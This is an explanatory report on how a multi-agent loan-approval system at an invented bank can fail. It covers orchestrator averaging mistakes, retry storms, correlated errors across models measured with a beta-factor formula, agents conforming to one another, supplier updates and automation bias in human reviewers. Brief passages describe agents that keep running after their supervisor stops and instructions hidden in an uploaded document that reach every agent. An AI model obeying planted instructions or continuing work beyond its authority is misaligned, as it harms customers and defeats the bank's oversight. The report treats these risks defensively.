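For another application, the credit score and the affordability check both support approval, but the fraud score falls in the doubtful range and the fraud agent returns "refer". The orchestrator counts an approval as 1, a referral as 0.5 and a refusal as 0, and approves any application with an average above 0.8:

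(1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83

The bank's rules require a doubtful fraud score to go to a reviewer whatever the other results are, so averaging the results is the wrong method. An orchestrator can make the same mistake without arithmetic by summarising the case as "two strong results and one minor concern".

If 40 of the bank's 100 daily referrals are made only because the fraud score is doubtful, the orchestrator now approves all 40, or 800 a month. The reviewers receive 60 cases a day instead of 100, which may look like an improvement.

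The training methods in Zhang's review combine results by having a language model summarise them. Zhang calls this "lossy and uncalibrated", meaning that the summary loses details and does not reliably show how certain each agent was. None of the methods explicitly models that uncertainty.

### Deciding when to stop

Zhang found no method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Existing systems usually stop when an outside check confirms the answer or after a fixed number of steps. An orchestrator that stops too early might approve a loan before the fraud result arrives. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of an agent system that uses many tools, warns that repeated time-outs can push an agent towards a final answer it has barely verified.

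An orchestrator can also keep trying for too long. Suppose the credit-scoring service becomes slow and the orchestrator resends each unanswered request. A retry can succeed when the fault is temporary, but *ChromaFlow* notes that retrying only wastes time and money when the cause is permanent, such as a missing file. If the service is slow because of too much traffic, retries add to that traffic.

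The extra traffic multiplies when several layers retry. The orchestrator may retry the credit-score agent, which retries the scoring service, which retries the credit reference agency. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for the average number of requests that reach the last service for each original request:

[(1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − *p*)]ᵈ

Here *p* is the probability that an attempt fails, *n* is the number of retries each layer allows, and *d* is the number of layers. With three retries, three layers and half of all attempts failing, the limit is 6.6. If every attempt fails, each layer tries four times, and one loan application can produce 4³ = 64 requests to the agency.

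Retries can also keep a service down after the original problem has passed. Zhang and Wang tested this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) on a server that runs language models, like the one behind the credit-score agent. Requests arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60%. Without retries, service recovered 8 to 9 minutes after the surge. With up to three retries per request, the server delivered no answers to requests made in the 12 minutes after the surge. If each request is tried four times, requests at 60% of capacity create a load of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity, so the retries alone could keep the server overloaded.

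Cancelling work on requests that the sender had abandoned helped, but the server still delivered only 12–38% of the answers, and service did not recover in any run. Each retry joined the back of the queue and typically reached the server less than half a second before its time limit expired, so most of the server's work was reading prompts for requests it would soon cancel.

Two other remedies did restore service. One limited retries to 10% of first attempts, but many requests from the surge never received an answer. The other attached each retry to the work already under way for the same request, and every request eventually received an answer, though some came late. The second remedy suits a loan process better, because every application needs a score. It fails if the server cancels abandoned work at once, since the retry then has nothing to join, but waiting 10 seconds before cancelling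 fixed this. Zhang and Wang used artificial traffic with long prompts and a two-minute time limit, so recovery times at a bank would differ.

The timing of retries matters as well. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test in which the main provider failed and 100 requests moved to a backup at the same moment. The backup accepted a few and rejected the rest. The system retried all the rejected requests together after exactly two seconds, and this cycle locked it out of the backup. Random waiting times spread out the retries and let the provider's limit reset.

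An overload, unlike a wrong route or a missing statement, affects applications that the orchestrator handled correctly and any other part of the bank that uses the same service.

Stopping the orchestrator does not always stop the work it has assigned. Reid and colleagues warn of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. If a customer withdraws an application, for example, the credit-score agent might still request a report that leaves a mark on the customer's credit record. Reid and colleagues therefore advise interrupting agents mid-task when permissions change, rather than checking permissions only at the start.

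### How many failures start with the orchestrator

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often the orchestrator is at fault when a system fails. They built four systems, one each for research reports, programming, web browsing and answering questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o was the orchestrator in each, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o ran the other agents, called executors. They tested the systems on several sets of tasks and labelled each failure by hand, attributing errors in planning or routing to the orchestrator and errors in using tools to an executor.

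On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of failures and the executors caused the rest. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in the document-retrieval system, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. The executors' share was highest, at 36.2%, in web browsing, partly because of broken image links and unexpected page content. Across the systems, the orchestrator often lost track of what it had already done, and then repeated steps or stopped too soon.

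These figures are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often an orchestrator fails. They also somewhat overstate its responsibility, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. An orchestrator that notices an executor's mistake can change the plan and recover, so the mistake never appears among the failures. Recovering also gives the orchestrator more to reason about, and so more chances to go wrong.

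A further experiment supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues measured how uncertain the orchestrator was about which agent to use next:

*H* = −∑ᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the orchestrator chooses agent *i*. *H* is 0 when the choice is certain and 2 when four agents are equally likely. In a curve fitted to these measurements, the initial swing in uncertainty had a size of 3.16. The size fell to 0.49 when the team replaced the executors' outputs with correct evidence, and rose to 9.85 when the team added faulty signals. Much of the orchestrator's difficulty therefore came from the material it received.

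More reasoning did not make models better orchestrators. GPT-5 got 30.2% of steps right on a low reasoning setting and 25.1% on a high one, which also used about three times as many tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's own long reasoning crowds out its instructions and the other agents' reports. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so a bank would need to repeat the comparison with its own models.

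### The case for a central orchestrator

An orchestrator can compare results that no specialist sees together. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by comparing a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 260 combinations had the same tools and the same total token budget.

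The study's best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures do not mean that 17 or 4 times as many tasks failed. They estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work resulted from poor coordination. The differences in failed tasks were much smaller:

| Arrangement | Error growth in the record of the run | Tasks failed | Average turns |
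|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined without comparison | 17.2 | 63.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | 52.3% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator, plus messages between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues report that tasks failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as they did with a single agent. The averages in the table are 1.18 for separate agents and 1.01 for agents under an orchestrator. Central coordination thus prevented most of the extra failures from dividing the work, but on average it did no better than a single agent and took nearly four times as many turns.

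Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. On questions for a financial analyst, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Separate agents still gained 57% on these questions, so much of the benefit came from dividing the work rather than from central coordination.

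An orchestrator cut success on Minecraft planning tasks from 56.8% to 28.2%, a relative loss of 50.3%. Each step depended on the one before, and the orchestrator gave agents needless jobs, such as checking an inventory that all of them could already see. Separate agents did worse, with a loss of 70.0%. An orchestrator changed results by about 3% or less on office tasks, web research and software repair, but lowered success on command-line tasks by 19.2%.

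Three of the checks in the loan process can run at the same time, but the other steps must follow in order. An orchestrator is most likely to help with those three checks.

Coordination usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Stronger models exceed that level more often, which weakens the case for using an orchestrator to improve accuracy. However, three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research scored at or below that level on their own, and all three did 3 to 14 percentage points better with an orchestrator.

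An orchestrator also reduced some errors it might be expected to cause. Agents failed to use already established information in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator and 24.1% when they worked separately. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Under an orchestrator, 1.8% of cases involved misunderstandings between agents or conflicts over tasks, which cannot occur when agents never communicate.

Dividing the work also makes answers easier to review, even when it doesn't make them more accurate. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 20 three-step sums. It got the right answer whether it worked in one go or split the task first, but the answers it gave in one go contained only 37% of the intermediate results. A reviewer would need those results to find out why the bank refused a loan.

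### How one part can both cause and catch errors

Suppose the bank's specialists make mistakes that would lead to 40 wrong decisions a day. The orchestrator catches 30 of these but makes 20 new mistakes in other applications, so the bank makes 30 wrong decisions a day. The orchestrator is responsible for two-thirds of them, close to the share that Zhu and colleagues found. It still makes the process safer, because its checks prevent more wrong decisions than its mistakes cause.

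The balance depends on which errors the orchestrator can catch. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues put five kinds of fault into a chain of calculations carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then presented the same calculations as a loan approval with an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. They measured spread by the "cascade radius", the number of later stages with a wrong result. In these chains the maximum was 2. The table gives the results for 30 runs with each fault:

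| Fault | Correct at the end, plain sums | Cascade radius | Correct at the end, loan version | Cascade radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.6 |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 1.4 | 40% | 1.2 |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Earlier results conflict | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| An agent acts too soon | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

When the tool failed, Claude recovered by working out the sum itself. That would be a poor remedy in the loan process, because an agent that estimates a credit score when the scoring service is down creates a new error. For the last three faults, retries reproduced the same wrong result and delayed its discovery.

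Two other Claude models, one stronger and one weaker, showed nearly the same pattern with the plain sums. Errors spread further in longer chains. Excluding tool failures, they reached an average of 0.93 later stages in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven. Some of this growth follows from the design, since each stage needs the previous stage's number. The experiment had one model play every role in turn, so it is better evidence of how a model responds to a bad input than of how separate agents interact.

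Chen and colleagues then told the model to look for anomalies and correct them. When they also gave it a trusted copy of the previous stage's result, it recovered from 67% of the hidden faults. Without the copy, it recovered from only 8%, about the same as with no such instruction.

Likewise, the bank's orchestrator could catch the nurse's misread income only if it received something to check the figure against, such as her bank statements, along with the specialists' results.

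## When several steps depend on the same model, data or provider

Checking one result against another helps only if the two can go wrong separately. In the invented bank's loan process they often cannot, because the steps use the same records, base model and suppliers. When one of these shared dependencies fails, several steps can fail together, even though no step has passed an error to another.

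### What the loan steps share

The table lists the bank's shared dependencies, from the data about one customer up to the computers that run the whole process. A visible failure stops work or produces an error message, while in a silent failure the process keeps running and gives wrong results. The bank in this example buys its credit reports and identity data from the same credit reference agency.

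| Shared dependency | Steps that fail together | How the failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record and credit reference file | Identity and fraud check, credit score, affordability | Silent: the steps use the same wrong address or debt |
| Shared memory (notes that agents save for later cases) | Every step whose agent reads the note | Silent: the same mistake recurs for many customers |
| Base model and common prompts | All five | Silent: agents misread the same kind of document in the same way |
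| Login and permission service | Every step that opens a record or calls a tool | Usually visible: requests fail |
| Model provider | All five | Visible in an outage, silent after an update that changes answers |
| Cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) | All five, and perhaps the standby systems too | Visible: everything stops |

A faulty note in shared memory can do more damage than a faulty customer record. Suppose the intake agent saves a note that a large local employer's payslips show pay before tax, when they show pay after tax. Agents that read the note will deduct tax a second time for every customer who works there.

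The permission service can also fail silently. If the fraud agent loses access to the bank's list of fraud warnings, a badly designed search returns an empty list instead of an error, and every applicant appears to have a clean record.

During an outage at the model provider, the statistical credit model still works, but no agent can send it any data. A standby model from another company would help unless it ran in the same cloud region and the whole region failed. When Amazon Web Services had an outage in October 2025, many firms learned how much they ran in one region.

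Outages attract more attention than silent failures but may do less harm. If the loan process stops for half a working day, about 500 applications are delayed, and the bank knows within minutes. If the base model misreads a payslip format that 5% of applicants use, the process keeps running and the error affects 50 applications a day. After a month, 1,000 customers may have received a decision based on the wrong income.

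### Why agreement can be weak evidence

An applicant shares a name and date of birth with a stranger, and the credit reference agency has merged their files. The fraud agent finds that the applicant's address does not match the file and returns a warning. The credit-score agent finds the stranger's missed payments and returns a high probability of default. The orchestrator receives two bad results from two specialist agents and refuses the loan. Both results come from one mistake at the agency, so the credit score provides almost no evidence beyond the fraud warning.

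Agreement between agents can be just as misleading when the results are favorable. A criminal who has taken over a customer's account changes the address in the customer record. The fraud agent then finds that the address on the application matches the record, and the credit-score agent finds a long history of repaid loans. Both agents have done their tasks correctly with the data they received.

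A shared base model has a similar effect even when the agents read different documents. If the model tends to overlook minus signs in a certain typeface, the fraud agent may miss one on a bank statement and the credit-score agent may miss one on a credit report. The orchestrator should therefore give less weight to the two agents' agreement the more often they are both wrong on the same application.

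### The beta-factor formula

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, which they use for equipment such as the standby pumps in nuclear power stations. If each of two checks fails with probability *p*, then

P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Here β is the fraction of each check's failures that come from a cause affecting both checks. (It is not the β in the model of how a false statement spreads between agents.) The first term covers those shared failures, and the second covers cases where both checks happen to fail for separate reasons.

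Suppose the fraud check and the credit score are each wrong on 2% of applications. If they are independent, β is 0 and both are wrong on

0.02² = 0.04%

of applications. If β is 0.1, both are wrong on

0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.002 + 0.000324 = 0.23%

That is nearly six times as often, even though nine-tenths of each check's failures are still independent of the other check. The table shows the effect on the bank's 20,000 applications a month.

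| β | Both checks wrong | Applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 46 |
| 0.3 | 0.62% | 124 |
| 0.5 | 1.01% | 202 |
| 1 | 2.00% | 400 |

The formula also shows why adding a third check may help little. If it has the same weakness as the first two, β*p* stays at 0.2% and only coincidental shared errors become rarer. All three checks would be wrong on about 40 applications a month, compared with 46 for two. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 would help much more, cutting the figure for two checks to about 27.

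Engineers can estimate β for pumps from long failure records. They also look for features the pumps share, such as design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. Language models also share features, including training data and prompts. But a bank cannot inspect most of the training data, and a supplier may replace a model before the bank has collected enough failures to study.

Cases where both checks are wrong are also rare. If staff worked out the right answers for 1,000 old applications, the bank would expect to find only two or three such cases, and by chance it might find none or five. There may also be no single value of β, because two agents might rarely fail together on clear scans but nearly always on faint ones.

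In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the beta factor to language-model agents, treating it as an assumption to vary rather than a quantity they could measure. In their test, three models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency's website and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 runs, a small Qwen model failed in 30, and a majority vote failed once.

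The team calculated that the vote would fail on 3.6–6.2% of requests if the models' errors were independent. Raising β to 1 increased the top of this range only to 7.2%, because the calculation defines the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model hardly ever failed. The small increase therefore doesn't show that shared errors are harmless. If errors were independent, the two weaker models should have failed together in about three runs. They never did, but with so few substances, that could easily be luck.

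### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A bank might hope to lower β by using base models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind this hope on more than 350 models. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They then counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results:

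| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Rate expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

This measure matters for the loan process because two different wrong answers can reveal a problem. If one agent misreads an income as £2,300 and another misreads it as £4,200, the orchestrator can refer the case, but it has no reason to if both misread it as £2,300.

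Two models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A bank that bought one of these models to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

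Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. An agent that reviews another agent's work can miss errors for the same reason.

The 60% figure describes whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't estimate β, which concerns how often both are wrong. Random guessing is also a low baseline, since a tempting wrong option would attract any reader. Some apparent errors may not be the models' fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that nearly all of 37 models chose the same wrong answer to certain questions, and traced this agreement to flaws in the test.

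Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed the problem, using newer models and other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

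Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

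For two checks that rarely fail, β is close to the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.39 would mean that both of the bank's checks were wrong on about 0.8% of applications, or 160 a month. That correlation may not apply to the bank's checks, because Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, often on sentences that people also disagree about. Still, it suggests that a β of 0.1 is not an especially cautious assumption.

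Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that a larger group will all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because the result depends on only 17 problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. When every model is wrong, neither voting nor any other way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

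The same pattern appears in specialised subjects. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

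Forecasting is closer to credit scoring, since both concern future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

### How far a different supplier helps

The 2026 studies are less clear about whether models from different companies make more varied mistakes. In Chen's tests on a mixed set of questions, the error correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

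In contrast, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The improvement depended on how differently the models erred. The set-up whose errors least resembled the original judge's improved on it by 10 points, while the set-up with the most similar errors improved on it by 3. The comparison covered only six set-ups, but it is a good reason for the bank to compare models' errors on its own old applications rather than rely on suppliers' names.

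Running the same model several times is usually the weakest form of checking. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model interpreted the same teammate in the card game Hanabi, and all three were wrong together far more often than they would have been by chance. Mixing models removed the part of this excess that was specific to the model. The rest came from situations that were hard for every model, just as a faint payslip would be hard for any model to read.

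### Agents that follow one another

Agents can also agree because one has read another's answer. If that answer is wrong, the result is a cascading failure rather than a common-cause failure, but the two look the same in the case file.

Researchers have studied this by adapting the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments. When the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, Asch's participants went along with it about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one model answered after seeing answers from six other agents. It followed a wrong majority more often as the majority grew, with a jump between five agents and six. With five, one agent still disagreed, so a single different answer seems to have made it much easier for the model to resist.

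*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) had models answer alone and then answer again after seeing six simulated responses. A wrong majority changed right answers more readily than a right majority changed wrong ones. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared group discussions among models with those among people. The models moved further towards their peers' choices than people did, and a single move towards a worse majority could cancel out the benefit of working as a group.

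The agents in these studies faced several peers at once, while an agent in the loan process would more often see one earlier result. Still, the bank can easily avoid the risk by having the orchestrator leave earlier results out of its requests, since the fraud, credit and affordability checks don't need them. If the orchestrator tells the affordability agent that the fraud check and credit score were both good, a third good result is weaker evidence because the first two may have influenced it.

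### Updates and other dependencies outside the bank

A provider can change several steps at once without the bank changing anything. Suppose the bank tests its agents in March and the model provider releases an update in April, which doesn't appear in the bank's change log. The new version treats a pension contribution on a payslip as extra income. The intake agent writes the inflated figure in the case file, and the affordability agent makes the same mistake when it checks the figure against the payslip.

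Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the provider withdraws it. Without a dated version, a test result may soon be out of date. Tunctürk and colleagues note that they called GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash by their general names, so anyone repeating the experiment might get different versions.

British banks and their suppliers have discussed this problem in the AI Consortium, a forum run by the Bank of England and the FCA. In October 2025, members named disruption from model updates as one of five main risks of relying on a few AI providers. They also warned that similar models, even from different vendors, could produce correlated errors (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2025). In February 2026, members added that firms have limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

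According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members at the same meeting also said that speed, autonomy and common dependencies can cause correlated failures within and between firms "even where the underlying AI models differ". Suppose the invented bank moves its fraud agent to a model from another company. The agent still reads the same case file and uses the same login service as the other agents, and it may run in the same cloud region. If a criminal hides instructions in an uploaded document, those instructions still reach every agent that opens it.

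The minutes record members' opinions, not measurements or the regulators' own position. But the members included people from large banks, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, who know the arrangements as customers or providers.

The survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026 shows how much firms rely on suppliers. Third parties provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary of the previous survey, gives the figures for 2024, and Lewis Silkin gives those for 2026:

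| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems or uses provided by third parties | About a third | 39% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

Legal 500 warns that the survey's respondents and the scope of its questions changed, which may explain part of the increases. The provider shares count business relationships, so they do not mean that 79% of AI systems would stop if the three largest cloud companies failed, or that those companies are likely to fail together.

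Firms also know less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation after a bad update, but the bank can't use it to predict which of its agents will misread a payslip.

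Many firms described their cloud providers as highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. The UK has rules for suppliers that are critical to the whole financial sector, but each bank still has to map its own dependencies to learn which steps would fail together.

### Whether a second model or supplier is worth the cost

If the bank uses several suppliers, it has to pay for more model calls, manage more contracts and test every prompt on each model. It also receives updates on several schedules and needs a rule for combining results or choosing between them, and that rule can fail too.

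Tunctürk and colleagues' majority vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The voting program then required the two remaining models to agree, so when the small Qwen model left out a hazard statement, the final answer left it out too. They calculated that a voting program that failed 5% of the time would raise the estimated failure rate to 8.3–10.8%, and the low end of that range was no better than Gemini alone.

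The case for a second supplier is strongest for outages. If the bank's model provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, it is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. With a standby provider and a β of 0.1, the beta-factor formula gives a joint outage of about 22 minutes a month. Joint outages would total only about one minute if the two providers failed independently, but the standby still removes about 90% of the lost time. This estimate assumes that the switch works and that the standby has room for all the traffic. In the *ContinuityBench* test, the standby did not have enough room.

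How much a second model helps with wrong answers depends on how the bank uses its answer. In a majority vote, weaker models can outvote the best one, as happened with Colombian law. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. But among models of similar quality, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model. The bank could therefore use a second model of similar quality to flag disagreements rather than to settle them.

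As in the nurse's case, comparing the recorded income with salary payments may be better still. If the applicant is paid into an account at the bank, an ordinary program could make the comparison using the bank's transaction records, so a base model's tendency to misread payslips would not affect it. The program would still stop in a cloud outage, and it couldn't check the income of customers who bank elsewhere.

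Flagging disagreements also creates work. If two models each misread 2% of applications and β is 0.1, both are wrong on 0.23%, and exactly one is wrong on

2 × (2% − 0.23%) ≈ 3.5%

The bank would catch most of the errors that a single model makes, but it would have about 35 disagreements a day to resolve. Even if a tenth of these were in cases that the orchestrator already refers, about 32 would be new. The ten reviewers have time for only 20 more cases a day, so the backlog would grow by about 12 a day unless the bank hired more staff or limited the second check to certain loans.

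## Staff who receive their tasks from the orchestrator

The ten reviewers, like the agents, are part of the loan process. They can pass on an error as easily as an agent can, and they can handle only a limited number of cases a day.

### Carrying out, approving and watching

Someone who carries out a task for the orchestrator, such as calling a customer or freezing an account, may see very little of the case. Suppose the orchestrator asks a staff member to call the nurse's employer and confirm basic pay of £2,300. The employer correctly says yes, and nobody mentions her £900 shift allowance. The case file now shows an income "confirmed by phone". Asking how much the employer paid her last month would have revealed the mistake. Freezing an account leaves even less room for a check, because the person may see only an account number and a reason code, and the customer loses access to the money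 at once.

An approver sees more, because the orchestrator sends a whole case with a proposed decision. The approver can notice that two figures conflict or that a reason makes no sense. But if the orchestrator skipped the fraud check, the approver has no fraud result to question and will miss the gap unless the screen lists every check that should have run.

Staff who watch results see only totals, so they will never notice the nurse's refusal among 900 automatic decisions, but they can notice a pattern. Suppose the bank normally refuses 300 of those 900 applications a day, and a misread payslip format adds 30 refusals. The daily total typically moves up or down by about 14 by chance alone, so one day with 330 refusals could be chance, but five such days in a row almost certainly would not be.

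### The five human roles

Mills describes five roles that divide approving and watching more finely. The examples below come from the review's table of bank activities, and the last column applies each role to the loan process.

| Role | Example in a bank | What the person can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's identity file | A misread fact, if the analyst opens the original documents |
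| Collaborator: works together with AI | An investigator and an AI system build a money-laundering case and test explanations | Missing evidence or a wrong turn, while there is still time to change course |
| Consultant: decides on AI's recommendations | An underwriter guides unusual lending decisions | A poor recommendation, but rarely an option the system left out |
| Approver: authorises prepared actions | An analyst approves a drafted report of suspicious activity | An error that is visible in the prepared file |
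| Observer: monitors results | A committee oversees how a system chooses which customers to help | A pattern across many cases, after some customers have felt the effects |

None of the five oversight roles covers the person who calls the employer, because that person works for the orchestrator much as a specialist agent does. A bank that describes its oversight only in terms of these roles could overlook such staff.

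Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a bank adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic, the human role stays the same, because nobody was making those decisions before. The staff who watch the 900 applications might therefore see no change in their job when an orchestrator replaces fixed software, even though the process can now fail in new ways.

### How staff pass an error on

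If the orchestrator had referred the nurse's application because of the poor scan, the reviewer's screen would show an income of £2,300, a default probability of 11.9%, £50 left each month and a recommendation to refuse. Everything on the screen is consistent, so the reviewer would have little reason to open the payslip, which is in another system.

A reviewer who suspects a mistake may let it pass if correcting it is a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens create the same problem by requiring one click to agree but a written explanation to disagree.

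The orchestrator may also determine how long a staff member spends on each case. If it assigns twelve cases for seven working hours, the person has an average of 35 minutes for each. If it marks some cases as simple and allows only ten minutes for each of those, a case it has misclassified may get the least attention.

Reviewers learn to agree with an orchestrator that has usually been right. If 95% of its recommendations are right, a reviewer with 12 cases a day sees a wrong one about every two days. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 95% of the time and catch no errors. A manager who looks only at the share of correct decisions could mistake this person for a good reviewer.

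Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

### Experiments with caseworkers, pathologists and bankers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to case handling. In it, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could control how often each caseworker's chatbot was right.

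| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right on their own, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with an incorrect one. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds from the 75% caseworkers achieved alone. However, only four of the 35 questions were easy.

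The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on hard questions. The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it was in fact was 0.04. Those who had agreed with their chatbot more often were more likely to agree with it again, whatever its quality.

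These caseworkers had been asked not to use Google or other tools, so they had no source to check a suggestion against. A loan reviewer who has time to open the payslip should do better. The questions were also deliberately hard, and about 37% of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those people in the main results because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention in their ordinary work.

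Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied experts on a task close to their normal work. Twenty-eight trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. AI improved their performance overall, but the team also found an automation bias rate of 7%. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert had been right alone and then followed wrong advice. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

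This research also uses a simple measure of how far advice moves a person:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. Suppose a reviewer reads the blurred payslip as £3,100, sees £2,300 in the case file and settles on £2,700. Then

*w* = (2,700 − 3,100) / (2,300 − 3,100) = 0.5

Averaging the two figures isn't sensible here because the nurse's income is a fact, and no document shows £2,700. Averaging can be sensible when two independent people estimate something uncertain. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.

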